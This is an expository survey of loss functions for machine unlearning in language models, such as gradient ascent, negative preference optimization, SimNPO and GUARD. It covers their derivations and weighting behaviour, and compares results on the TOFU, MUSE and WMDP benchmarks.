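# Beyond Negative Preference Optimization: Divergence-Based and Reweighted Losses for Making Language Models Forget

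## What is a forgetting loss, and what did negative preference optimization change?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. For large language models, the reasons are mostly legal or protective. For example, a person may invoke a right to have personal data erased, a publisher may object to a model that can recite its books, or a developer may want a public model to know less about building pathogens. The data is hard to remove because training spreads what the model learns from a text across billions of weights. The only sure remedy is to retrain without the data, which takes far too much computation to do for every request. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, call this exact unlearning, and they call procedures that aim for the same result with less computation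 approximate unlearning. Many approximate methods fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, and differ mainly in the loss function, the number that this extra training reduces.

The forget set holds the question-answer pairs or texts that the model should stop reproducing. The retain set holds other data, used to preserve what the model should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the retrained model is one trained without the forget set. Most researchers judge unlearning by how close the resulting model is to the retrained model. By that standard, driving the probability of the old answer to zero goes too far, because a model that never read about a novelist will still sometimes guess her birthplace correctly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, instead aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, though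 they add that the two goals usually lead to similar results.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual objective as a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss (on the forget set) + λ × retain loss (on the retain set)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, and the methods differ in their forget loss.

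### Gradient ascent

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and fifty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.005. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood of an answer with probability p is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Ordinary training lowers it.

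Gradient ascent (GA) does the reverse on the forget set. It minimises

GA loss = log p

averaged over the forget examples. The reasoning is that if training on these examples put the knowledge in, running the same training backwards should take it out. Adding an ordinary retain loss to GA gives the method called gradient difference.

The GA loss, log p, has no lower limit. It is −1.0 at p = 0.36, −4.6 at one in a hundred and −13.8 at one in a million, so training never reaches a point where the answer counts as forgotten and the updates ease off. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy classifier that multiplies an input x by a weight vector for each class and converts the results to probabilities. For the class to be forgotten, the gradient of log p with respect to its weights is (1 − p)x, which is half of x at p = 0.5 and almost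 all of x at p = 0.001. The gradient therefore grows as p falls and then levels off near x, so each further step moves the weights about the same distance farther from where they began.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues reach the same diagnosis by a different argument. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, and they blame the factor 1/p, which grows as a token's probability p falls. In the toy classifier, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)x, which would shrink to zero along with p, but multiplying by 1/p cancels the factor p and leaves (1 − p)x.

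Because the same weights also handle other text, forgetting updates that never shrink eventually damage abilities or knowledge outside the forget set, which is called over-forgetting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked it with the dot product of two gradients, one of the forgetting loss and one of the model's performance on chosen data. A large negative value means that the update hurts performance on that data. With GA on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the value for the forget data fell from about zero to −350,000 within about 60 steps, and the value for the other data also fell on a similar scale. Adding a retain loss helps but cannot fully solve the problem, because the forgetting loss has no lower bound and can always fall enough to offset a rise in the retain loss.

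### Dropping the preferred answer

Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts from a method for a different job. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one that people preferred, y_w, and one that they did not, y_l. Its loss for a pair is

DPO loss = −(1/β) log σ( β log(p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)) − β log(p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l)) )

Here p is the probability under the current model and p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant called the inverse temperature. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the reference model, or when the dispreferred answer becomes less probable relative to it.

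A forget set supplies answers that nobody wants and no preferred answers to set against them. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the y_w term, take the original model as the reference, and double the constant in front:

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log(p/p_ref) ) = (2/β) log( 1 + (p/p_ref)^β )

The second form follows because σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t).

The gradient is where the loss becomes easy to understand. Write r for the ratio p/p_ref. The original model stays frozen, so the gradient of r is r times the gradient of log p. The chain rule then gives

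gradient of NPO loss = (2/β) × β r^(β−1) × r × (gradient of log p) / (1 + r^β) = ( 2r^β / (1 + r^β) ) × (gradient of log p)

The last factor is the GA update. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p_ref^β gives the forgetting weight, the factor by which NPO multiplies that update:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start p equals p_ref and w is exactly 1, which is the reason for the doubled constant. NPO begins as gradient ascent and then turns itself down as the answer becomes less likely than it was. If p happens to rise above p_ref, the weight climbs above 1, toward a limit of 2. How quickly it falls depends on β:

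| p as a fraction of p_ref | w at β = 1 | w at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1/10^15 | about 0 | 0.06 |

With β = 1, the update has nearly stopped once the answer is a hundred times less likely, while with β = 0.1 it still runs at three quarters of full strength. Zhang and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, w approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes GA again. The last row is realistic because p is a product over a whole answer, so halving the probability of each token in a fifty-token answer divides p by about 10^15. With β = 1, the weight would have vanished long before the individual tokens had moved that far, which is a good reason to prefer a small β for long answers.

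The NPO loss also has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches as p goes to zero. The bound alone would not prevent drift, since p can always get smaller, but the fading weight slows the drift. Zhang and colleagues prove the slowdown for logistic regression, with no more forget examples than input dimensions and with inputs that barely overlap. The parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. This setting is much simpler than a language model, so the proof supports the intuition more than it predicts results for language models.

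### The parts that later losses change

NPO combines several design choices, most of which its derivation doesn't require. For instance, it takes the comparison with the original model from DPO, and it gives each answer a single weight only because DPO scores whole answers. Much of the later work keeps NPO's general form and replaces one part.

| Part of the loss | Choice in NPO | Alternatives in later losses |
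|---|---|---|
| Reference | The original model's probability for the same answer | No original model at all |
| Unit that gets a weight | The whole answer | Each token |
| Shape of the weight | 2r^β / (1 + r^β) | Other curves, or extra weight for tokens that carry the fact |
| Replacement answer | None | A fixed refusal, a plausible false answer, or a target distribution |
| Measure of distance | The logarithm of a probability ratio | Other divergences between distributions |
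| Retain data | An optional second term | A different retain loss, or no retain data |

Fan and colleagues, for example, remove the original model and divide the log-probability by the answer's length, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues weight each token by its own probability. The parts of a loss also interact. Without the original model, the loss needs another way to determine when an answer's probability is low enough, and a method that supplies a replacement answer may need a fading weight less.

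### TOFU and its two scores

Claims that one of these choices works better than another rest on a few benchmarks. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for unlearning experiments, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) name TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three that researchers cite and use most.

To build *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them in pretraining, so producing a retrained model only requires fine-tuning the pretrained model on the retain set.

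Forget quality (FQ) is computed from the Truth Ratio. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues take five false answers worded like the true one, average their length-adjusted probabilities, and divide by the length-adjusted probability of a paraphrase of the true answer. The ratio is low when the model remembers the answer. FQ is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of ratios from the unlearned and retrained models at the point where they differ most. By convention, an FQ above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting, because the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant.

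Model utility (MU) measures performance on material the model should not forget. It combines answer probability, word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE) and the Truth Ratio on each of three question sets: the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. MU is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single score near zero makes MU low.

Maini and colleagues tried GA, gradient difference, GA with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data, and training on replies like "I don't know". None of the four crossed the 0.05 threshold on the 1% split. Zhang and colleagues checked the model after every gradient step and found some baselines above the threshold on that split, but GA peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. On the 5% split, only NPO and its variants passed. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most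 of the model's utility. These comparisons use the epoch at which each method reached its best FQ. This favours unstable methods like GA, so NPO's advantage is probably real, but a developer without a retrained model could not identify that epoch.

In these experiments, the retain loss improved forgetting as well as protecting utility. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5 on the 10% split, and FQ rose along with MU until the weight reached 2, then fell. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact. Asked about the occupations of one fictitious author's parents, the model trained with both terms named a blacksmith and a midwife, a wrong answer of the kind the retrained model might give. GA with a retain loss repeated the syllable "narr". With the retain weight raised to 5 and 12, NPO passed the FQ threshold when forgetting 50% and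 90% of the authors, with MU above 0.55.

FQ is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions. The 1% split has only 40, so a high FQ there is weaker evidence than the same figure on 400. FQ also requires a retrained model, which nobody has outside a benchmark. MU doesn't cover the forget set, so a model can produce gibberish about the forgotten authors and still score well. Methods tested on TOFU also get the exact retain set, which Maini and colleagues themselves doubt anyone would have in practice.

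### Extraction strength

Another score, extraction strength (ES), measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given before it can recite the rest. The model receives the question and the first k tokens of the answer, then continues with its most likely token at each step. ES is 1 − k/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest value at which the model reproduces the remainder exactly. A model that recites a 20-token answer from the question alone scores 1, and one that needs the first five tokens scores 0.75. ES should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Computing it doesn't require a retrained model.

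*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) recommends ES because its values before and after an attack stay closely correlated. The attacks tested were jailbreak prompts, decoding from the model's middle layers, a little retraining on the forgotten data, and random changes to tokens. ES was the most robust metric under retraining, and ROUGE was the least.

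Dorna and colleagues later tested 12 metrics on a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. They built 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that did not, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ES scored 0.92 and the Truth Ratio 0.95. They then retrained unlearned models on the forget data and checked whether each metric recovered faster than it did for a model that had never seen the data. On this test, where 1 is best, ES scored 0.68 and the Truth Ratio only 0.43. A short bout of training may therefore bring back the knowledge in a model with a high FQ. Many metrics share this weakness, and in *SoK*, a survey, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) discuss evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

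ES is also flawed because it requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that a mismatch at one late position distorts the score. Suppose a model reproduces a 20-token answer perfectly except for token 19. The prefix must then include token 19 before the rest can match, so k is 19 and ES is 0.05. This low score makes it look as though the model has forgotten the answer, even though it reproduced 19 of the 20 tokens.

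### MUSE and the difference between forgetting and collapse

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented authors. One forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles, and the other is the Harry Potter books, with pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. VerbMem measures recitation by giving the model the opening of a passage and using ROUGE to compare its continuation with the original. KnowMem measures knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions about the text with the correct ones. Lee and colleagues compute KnowMem on the forget set, where it should fall to about the retrained model's level, and on the retain set, where it measures utility.

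PrivLeak tests for traces of training on the forget set. An attack tries to distinguish forget-set passages from similar passages that the model wasn't trained on, based on the probabilities the model assigns to each passage's least likely tokens. PrivLeak is the relative difference, in percent, between the attack's accuracy on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. A large negative value means that the forget set still looks like training data, while a large positive value means that it looks too unfamiliar, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. Lee and colleagues accept anything from −5 to 5.

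Their results for the news articles, with β = 0.1 throughout, give a much less flattering picture of NPO than TOFU does:

| Model | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + ordinary retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
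| NPO + drift penalty on retain data | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

NPO alone reduced the model's utility to zero, just as GA did. Lee and colleagues stopped training at the first epoch in which utility fell below the retrained model's, so the fall from about 55 to zero happened within one epoch. The cause may be that at β = 0.1 the forgetting weight stays near 1 for a long time, as the table above shows, which makes NPO without a retain loss close to plain GA. Lee and colleagues did not vary β, so this remains a guess, but their result shows that the fading weight does not guarantee stability at every setting.

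The table also shows how each score can mislead. A KnowMem of zero on the forget set can indicate collapse, since the collapsed models score zero on everything while the retrained model scores 33.1. VerbMem can miss cases where a model forgets too little. The model trained using NPO with an ordinary retain loss almost stopped reciting the articles but still answered questions about them nearly as well as the original model. PrivLeak was 5.2 for the ruined GA model, just outside the accepted range, probably because a model that can no longer predict any news articles well does equally badly on seen and unseen ones. Dorna and colleagues add that attack-based scores of this type separate their two groups of models well but are not very robust to storing the weights at lower precision, even though this adds no knowledge.

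### WMDP

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests whether a model has forgotten a body of knowledge rather than particular documents. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would defeat the purpose. After unlearning, accuracy on these questions should fall toward 25%, the level expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, should hold. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's collections of specialist papers as the forget set and encyclopedia text as the retain set, and checks MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity in particular.

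No retrained model exists here because no one can list every pretraining document that touches on virology. The target is instead a low score on a multiple-choice test. A model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has lost the ability to pick a letter when a question mentions a pathogen. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

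## How should the push to forget be shared among examples?

The answers in a forget set usually differ in length and in how well the original model has memorized them. NPO accounts for these differences only by weighting each example according to how far the answer's probability has fallen below its probability under the original model, which serves as the reference. Fan and colleagues argue that this comparison directs forgetting effort to the wrong examples, a problem they call reference model bias.

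Fan and colleagues also object that NPO gives every example a weight of 1 at the start of training, regardless of its length or how well the model knows it. On TOFU's 5% split, most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch, and NPO lost more utility in the early epochs than the method they propose instead.

The complaint also covers later stages of unlearning. Suppose the original model gave answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.01, and unlearning has since lowered A to 0.01 and left B unchanged. The model is now equally unlikely to produce either answer, but with β = 1, the weight on A is 2 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 0.02, while the weight on B is still 1. Most of the push to forget therefore falls on B, which the model never knew well.

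### Removing the reference

The simplest repair, deleting p_ref from NPO's weight 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β), would turn NPO back into GA with twice the step size. The weight would become 2p^β / p^β, which is always 2, so it would no longer shrink as the model forgets an example.

Fan and colleagues instead borrow from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a variant of DPO by Meng, Xia and Chen. SimPO has no reference model and scores an answer by its log-probability divided by its length. Putting this score into NPO gives SimNPO:

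SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log p − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is a margin. Fan and colleagues set γ to zero by default because larger values reduced utility in their tests.

To find the forgetting weight, write q = p^(1/|y|), which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. With γ = 0, the loss becomes (2/β) log(1 + q^β). The gradient of log q is the gradient of log p divided by |y|, so the chain rule gives

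gradient of SimNPO loss = (1/|y|) × ( 2q^β / (1 + q^β) ) × (gradient of log p)

The fraction in the middle is NPO's weight with q in place of p and 1 in place of p_ref. SimNPO therefore compares every answer with the same reference, a model that gives every token probability 1. The factor 1/|y| compensates for length. Under NPO, a 50-token answer starts with roughly five times the total push of a 10-token answer, because log p is a sum over tokens.

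The table shows both weights for three invented answers, with β = 0.1 for NPO and β = 2.5 for SimNPO, which are typical of published settings.

| Answer, with q under the original model | NPO, at the start | NPO, when q = 0.5 | SimNPO, at the start | SimNPO, when q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, memorised (0.99) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| 50 tokens, memorised (0.99) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
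| 50 tokens, never learned (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

When q = 0.5, NPO pushes the never-learned answer about sixteen times harder than the memorised answer of the same length, even though the model gives both the same probability. SimNPO pushes both equally hard. SimNPO also needs a larger β than NPO, because NPO's p^β equals q^(β|y|), which makes NPO's effective β grow with answer length. SimNPO's weights are far smaller overall, which matters when training also includes a retain loss.

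### The evidence for SimNPO

Fan and colleagues first split TOFU's 5% forget set by answer length. After NPO, FQ was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They read this as a failure on short answers, but the evidence is weak because both figures are far above the 0.05 threshold and each half has only 100 questions.

Their test of memorisation is much stronger. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set plus one half of the 5% forget set, so the model had memorised that half and had never seen the other. They then trained it to forget both. NPO reached an FQ of 0.47 on the unseen half but 0.00 on the memorised half, with a utility of 0.49. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both halves, with a utility of 0.57.

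The standard TOFU task is less suited to exposing this bias because the original model gives the forget answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.99, so p_ref barely shows which ones the model knows best. Any advantage for SimNPO there probably comes from the length factor and the choice of β. One of Fan and colleagues' own results supports this reading. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes GA with each example's update divided by its length, and this change alone gave a much better FQ than ordinary gradient difference.

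Fan and colleagues also built a synthetic test from Markov chains, random processes that move between states with fixed probabilities. Of the ten states, retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, and two groups of forget sequences moved mostly among 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the sequences, then compared its predictions with the true transition probabilities during unlearning. When one forget group had sequences of 5 steps and the other had 20, NPO damaged the retain predictions more than SimNPO did at the same level of forgetting on the short group. When they left one forget group out of pretraining, NPO again produced a wider gap between the groups than SimNPO. The setup cleanly isolates length and memorisation, but it is very different from a model answering questions about authors.

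On the usual benchmarks, SimNPO came out level or ahead:

| Benchmark | Measure | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% | FQ / MU | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| TOFU, 10% | FQ / MU | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.62 |
| MUSE news | KnowMem, forget / retain | 56.9 / 37.6 | 44.8 / 39.7 |
| MUSE news | PrivLeak | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| MUSE books | KnowMem, retain | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| WMDP | Biosecurity accuracy / MMLU | 26% / 44% | 26% / 48% |

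The largest gain is in retained knowledge about Harry Potter, which doubled. Even so, a lot of damage remains. On TOFU's 5% split, the ROUGE score on retain questions was 0.54 after SimNPO, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model. PrivLeak on the news articles remained far outside the accepted range. On WMDP, both losses lowered MMLU accuracy by more than ten points from 59%. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text, left it at 57% but only lowered biosecurity accuracy to 32%.

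Fan and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models would relearn what they had forgotten. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs on a fifth of the 5% forget set, choosing either random examples or those with the shortest answers. SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and declined more slowly under both attacks. NPO's forget quality fell faster when the attack used the shortest answers than when it used random ones, as expected if NPO had only partly forgotten the short answers.

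### Why another group found the opposite

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, ran NPO and SimNPO on all three TOFU splits with a retain loss, and scored them with extraction strength. SimNPO left more extractable text on the forget set in all six comparisons:

| Model and split | ES on forget set, NPO | ES on forget set, SimNPO | ES on retain set, NPO | ES on retain set, SimNPO |
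|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.106 | 0.287 | 0.669 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.109 | 0.202 | 0.579 | 0.676 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.095 | 0.170 | 0.642 | 0.601 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.058 | 0.140 | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 0.394 | 0.498 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.469 | 0.470 |

At 1% and 5%, SimNPO forgot less but preserved more of the retain set. On Llama-2-7B at 10%, it did worse on both forgetting and retention.

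The choice of metric cannot explain the disagreement, because FQ also favoured NPO in Yang and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7B. At 5%, they measured an FQ of 0.052 for NPO and 0.0001 for SimNPO, while Fan and colleagues measured 0.79 and 0.99. Both methods ended up much farther from the retrained model in Yang and colleagues' runs, likely because the two groups trained for different lengths of time and with different settings.

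| Setting on TOFU | Fan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs, NPO | Up to 20 at 5%, 10 at 10% | 5 |
| Epochs, SimNPO | 10 | 5 |
| β searched, SimNPO | 1.5–3.5 at 5%, 2.5–5.5 at 10% | 2–3 |
| λ searched, NPO | 0.5–1.5 | 0.2–0.5 |
| λ searched, SimNPO | 0.05–0.25 | 0.2–0.3 |

Both papers define λ as the weight on the retain loss. By that definition, Yang and colleagues weighted the retain loss more heavily for SimNPO than Fan and colleagues did, and less heavily for NPO, which would produce the pattern they found at 1% and 5%. But the definition may not match the code. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes SimNPO's official implementation as setting a weight on the forget term for each task. If the published λ is that weight, a larger value strengthens forgetting, and the difference between the two groups' settings would have the opposite effect.

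Yang and colleagues' runs without a retain loss suggest that the balance between the forget and retain losses matters most. The gap between NPO and SimNPO nearly vanished in these runs. On Llama-2-7B at 1%, ES on the forget set was 0.095 for NPO and 0.094 for SimNPO. TOFU's standard optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates so that multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. A SimNPO weight of 0.02 therefore does no harm when the forget loss is used alone, but when a retain loss of normal size is added, the forget loss can lose most of its effect.

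Other results show how much SimNPO's performance depends on its settings. On the MUSE news articles with a retain loss, Fan and colleagues report a VerbMem of 2.3, while Yang and colleagues report 35.0 after the same number of epochs. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) settled on a margin of 1 for both TOFU's 5% and 10% splits, with β = 3.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second. Both β values are outside Yang and colleagues' range, and the margin differs from Fan and colleagues' default of zero. The search allowed no β above 5.5, so the best value for the 10% split may be higher. To get a fair baseline, *EvoMU* (2026) ran an exhaustive grid search over SimNPO's learning rate, β, retain weight and number of epochs on the 10% split.

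In a third comparison, *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found NPO and SimNPO nearly level. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, ROUGE on the forget set was 35.2 for NPO and 34.8 for SimNPO, and on the retain set it was 78.5 and 80.2. On WMDP with a retain loss, Yang and colleagues also found them within half a point of each other on biosecurity accuracy and MMLU. SimNPO's advantage on ordinary forget sets therefore looks small and dependent on tuning. The case for SimNPO is stronger when the model knows some of the forget set well and some of it hardly at all.

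### Weights based on the cost to retained data

An answer's probability indicates how much is left to forget, but not how much harm forgetting it will do elsewhere. Niu and colleagues' own method, GUARD, weights examples by that harm.

Let g_i be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on forget example i, and g_r the average gradient over the retain set. One small GA step on example i, with learning rate η, raises the retain loss by approximately η × (g_i · g_r). The dot product a_i = g_i · g_r is therefore a forecast of the damage. GUARD turns it into a weight:

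ω_i = n × exp(−a_i/τ) / (sum of exp(−a_j/τ) over all n forget examples)

The weights average 1, so GUARD redistributes the push without changing its total weight. The temperature τ sets how unequal the weights are. With τ = 0.03, the value Niu and colleagues used, two examples with scores of 0 and 0.03 would get weights of 1.46 and 0.54. Niu and colleagues compute the weights once, on the original model, and keep them fixed throughout training. These weights can be combined with NPO's, which still shrink as each answer becomes less likely.

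Niu and colleagues prove that, for a single GA step, GUARD's advantage in retain loss is approximately η × (variance of the scores) / (τ − average score). This advantage disappears if every forget example overlaps equally with the retained data. They also give a condition under which GUARD loses no more retention than GA per unit of forgetting. This condition held in only 40% of random subsamples of the MUSE books and 28% of those from TOFU, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

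The results for GUARD are encouraging. On TOFU's 10% split, adding GUARD to NPO raised ROUGE on the retain set from 78.5 to 89.3 and slightly lowered ROUGE on the forget set, from 35.2 to 33.8. On MUSE news, KnowMem on the retain set rose from 37.2 to 50.0 with little change on the forget set. PrivLeak worsened from 93.0 to 98.2, though both values are far outside the accepted range. GA's retain ROUGE remained low with GUARD, rising only from 0.2 to 22.4.

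The method needs only a small amount of retain data to compute its scores. Computing them from a random fifth of the retain set gave a retain ROUGE of 87.2, and using question-answer pairs invented by GPT-4 gave 86.1, though training still used the full retain set.

Averages over the forget set can hide examples that were poorly forgotten. GUARD pushes least on the examples that overlap most with retained data, and may forget them least. If each example is a different person's deletion request, a good average doesn't guarantee that the request was met for the person whose record received a weight of 0.5.

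Several related methods use other signals of influence, meaning the effect of one training example on the model:

- *RapidUn* (2025) weights both forget and retain examples by estimated influence, with an average weight of 1 in each set.
- *IMU* (2025) recomputes its influence weights at every epoch. When the task was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, they settled after about two epochs and moved closer together. If language models behave similarly, weights computed only once may soon be out of date.
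- *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) sets the effort for each example by how closely it is entangled with retain data. It also shows the forget loss rising past the retrained model's level as training continues, so a good allocation still needs a stopping rule.
- *When unlearning is free* (2025) proposes to find forget examples with so little influence that nobody needs to unlearn them, using an estimate that requires no retraining.

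### Uneven memorisation and uneven requests

If some examples are harder to forget than others, the result of comparing methods may partly depend on which examples the researchers drew. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this by running gradient difference and NPO on random selections of forget examples. They repeated each experiment five times and stopped unlearning once memorisation fell below a fixed threshold. NPO did better on most selections, but gradient difference did better on some.

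Feng and colleagues propose a difficulty score called Memory Removal Difficulty. To compute it, they add small random noise to the model's weights, measure the relative change in each token's log-probability, sum over the answer and average over many draws of noise. A small score means the noise changes the answer's log-probabilities little, which they take as a sign that the answer will be hard to forget. By their analysis, frequent examples and simple sentences such as "The cat is sleeping" are hard to forget, while rare examples and complicated sentences are easier.

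Their remedy is to sample easy examples more often at first and harder ones later, and they report faster convergence and better results. SimNPO does nearly the reverse, since in the first two epochs it gives the most weight to short answers, which Fan and colleagues consider hard. The two groups define difficulty differently, so both could be right about their own settings, but "hard examples first" is not an established rule.

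In a real corpus, one fact may appear thousands of times and another once. To isolate the effect of frequency on unlearning, *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trains language models from scratch on synthetic biographies that appear different numbers of times, then unlearns facts from the frequent and the rare ones separately.

Forget requests can also be lopsided, as a publisher's takedown list would be. *FaLW* (2026) studies long-tailed forget sets, in which a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes supply only a handful. On these sets, approximate unlearning strayed farthest from the desired result on the rare classes. The usual experiments miss this problem because randomly drawing 20% of the CIFAR-100 image dataset gives a nearly balanced forget set. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and whether it carries over to language models can't be tested on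 TOFU, where every author has exactly 20 questions.

### Requests that do not match what the model knows

In all the TOFU experiments except Fan and colleagues' memorisation test, the model has learned everything in the forget set. But someone who asks a company to erase their personal details cannot see which ones the model learned, so their request may include details it never learned and omit others that it did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study both problems in *Confess What You Know*.

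They took 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model trained on the first two groups only. The forget request always included the first group, and in one version it also included the third, which the model had never seen. Kim and colleagues then ran 60 steps of GA and recorded the average probability of the correct answers:

| Data | Before unlearning | Request covers known facts only | Request also includes unknown facts |
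|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

When the request covered only known facts, the omitted facts about the same authors became less likely, but no more so than facts about unrelated authors. The drop came from general damage to the model, rather than from forgetting that spread from one fact about a person to the others. A request that omits a memorised phone number will therefore probably not make the model forget it.

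Adding unknown facts barely helped the intended forgetting and greatly increased the harm to everything else. Kim and colleagues traced this to the gradients from the unknown facts, which overlapped much more with the retain gradient than those from the known facts did. As in the toy classifier, the GA gradient is larger for answers to which the model assigns low probability, so GA pushes hardest on the facts the model knows least.

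NPO's reference model offers little protection, because an unknown fact starts with the same weight of 1 as any other. SimNPO's weight starts lower when the model gives the answer a low probability, so SimNPO should do less damage. Kim and colleagues ran this analysis only with GA, so the prediction is untested in their setting. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' half-memorised forget set, where utility was 0.57 after SimNPO and 0.49 after NPO.

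Kim and colleagues change the forget set and keep the loss unchanged. Their method, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, breaks the reply into single claims, and prompts again for details about each. It keeps the claims that the model repeats consistently across several samples and turns them into questions for unlearning. CONFS needs no access to the training data, and it preserved utility better than other ways of building a forget set without that access. The resulting set can include false claims that the model repeats consistently, which the person may well want removed too. It will miss anything that the model learned but does not output when prompted.

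## Why weight each token instead of the whole answer?

Suppose the original model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.9, and unlearning has lowered each one to 0.8. The model would still recite the answer, because each token is still by far the most likely at its position. But the probability of the whole answer is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it has fallen to (0.8/0.9)^50, or about 0.0028, of its original value. With β = 1, NPO's weight is 2 × 0.0028 / 1.0028, or about 0.006, so NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. Applying the same formula to each token separately gives each one a weight of 2 × 0.889 / 1.889, or about 0.94.

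Wang and colleagues saw this early stop in practice. On TOFU's 5% split, NPO's average weight dropped quickly from 1 toward 0, and at β = 1 or 2 training had nearly converged by step 15 of about 60. A smaller β postpones the stop. At β = 0.1, the weight in the example would still be 0.71.

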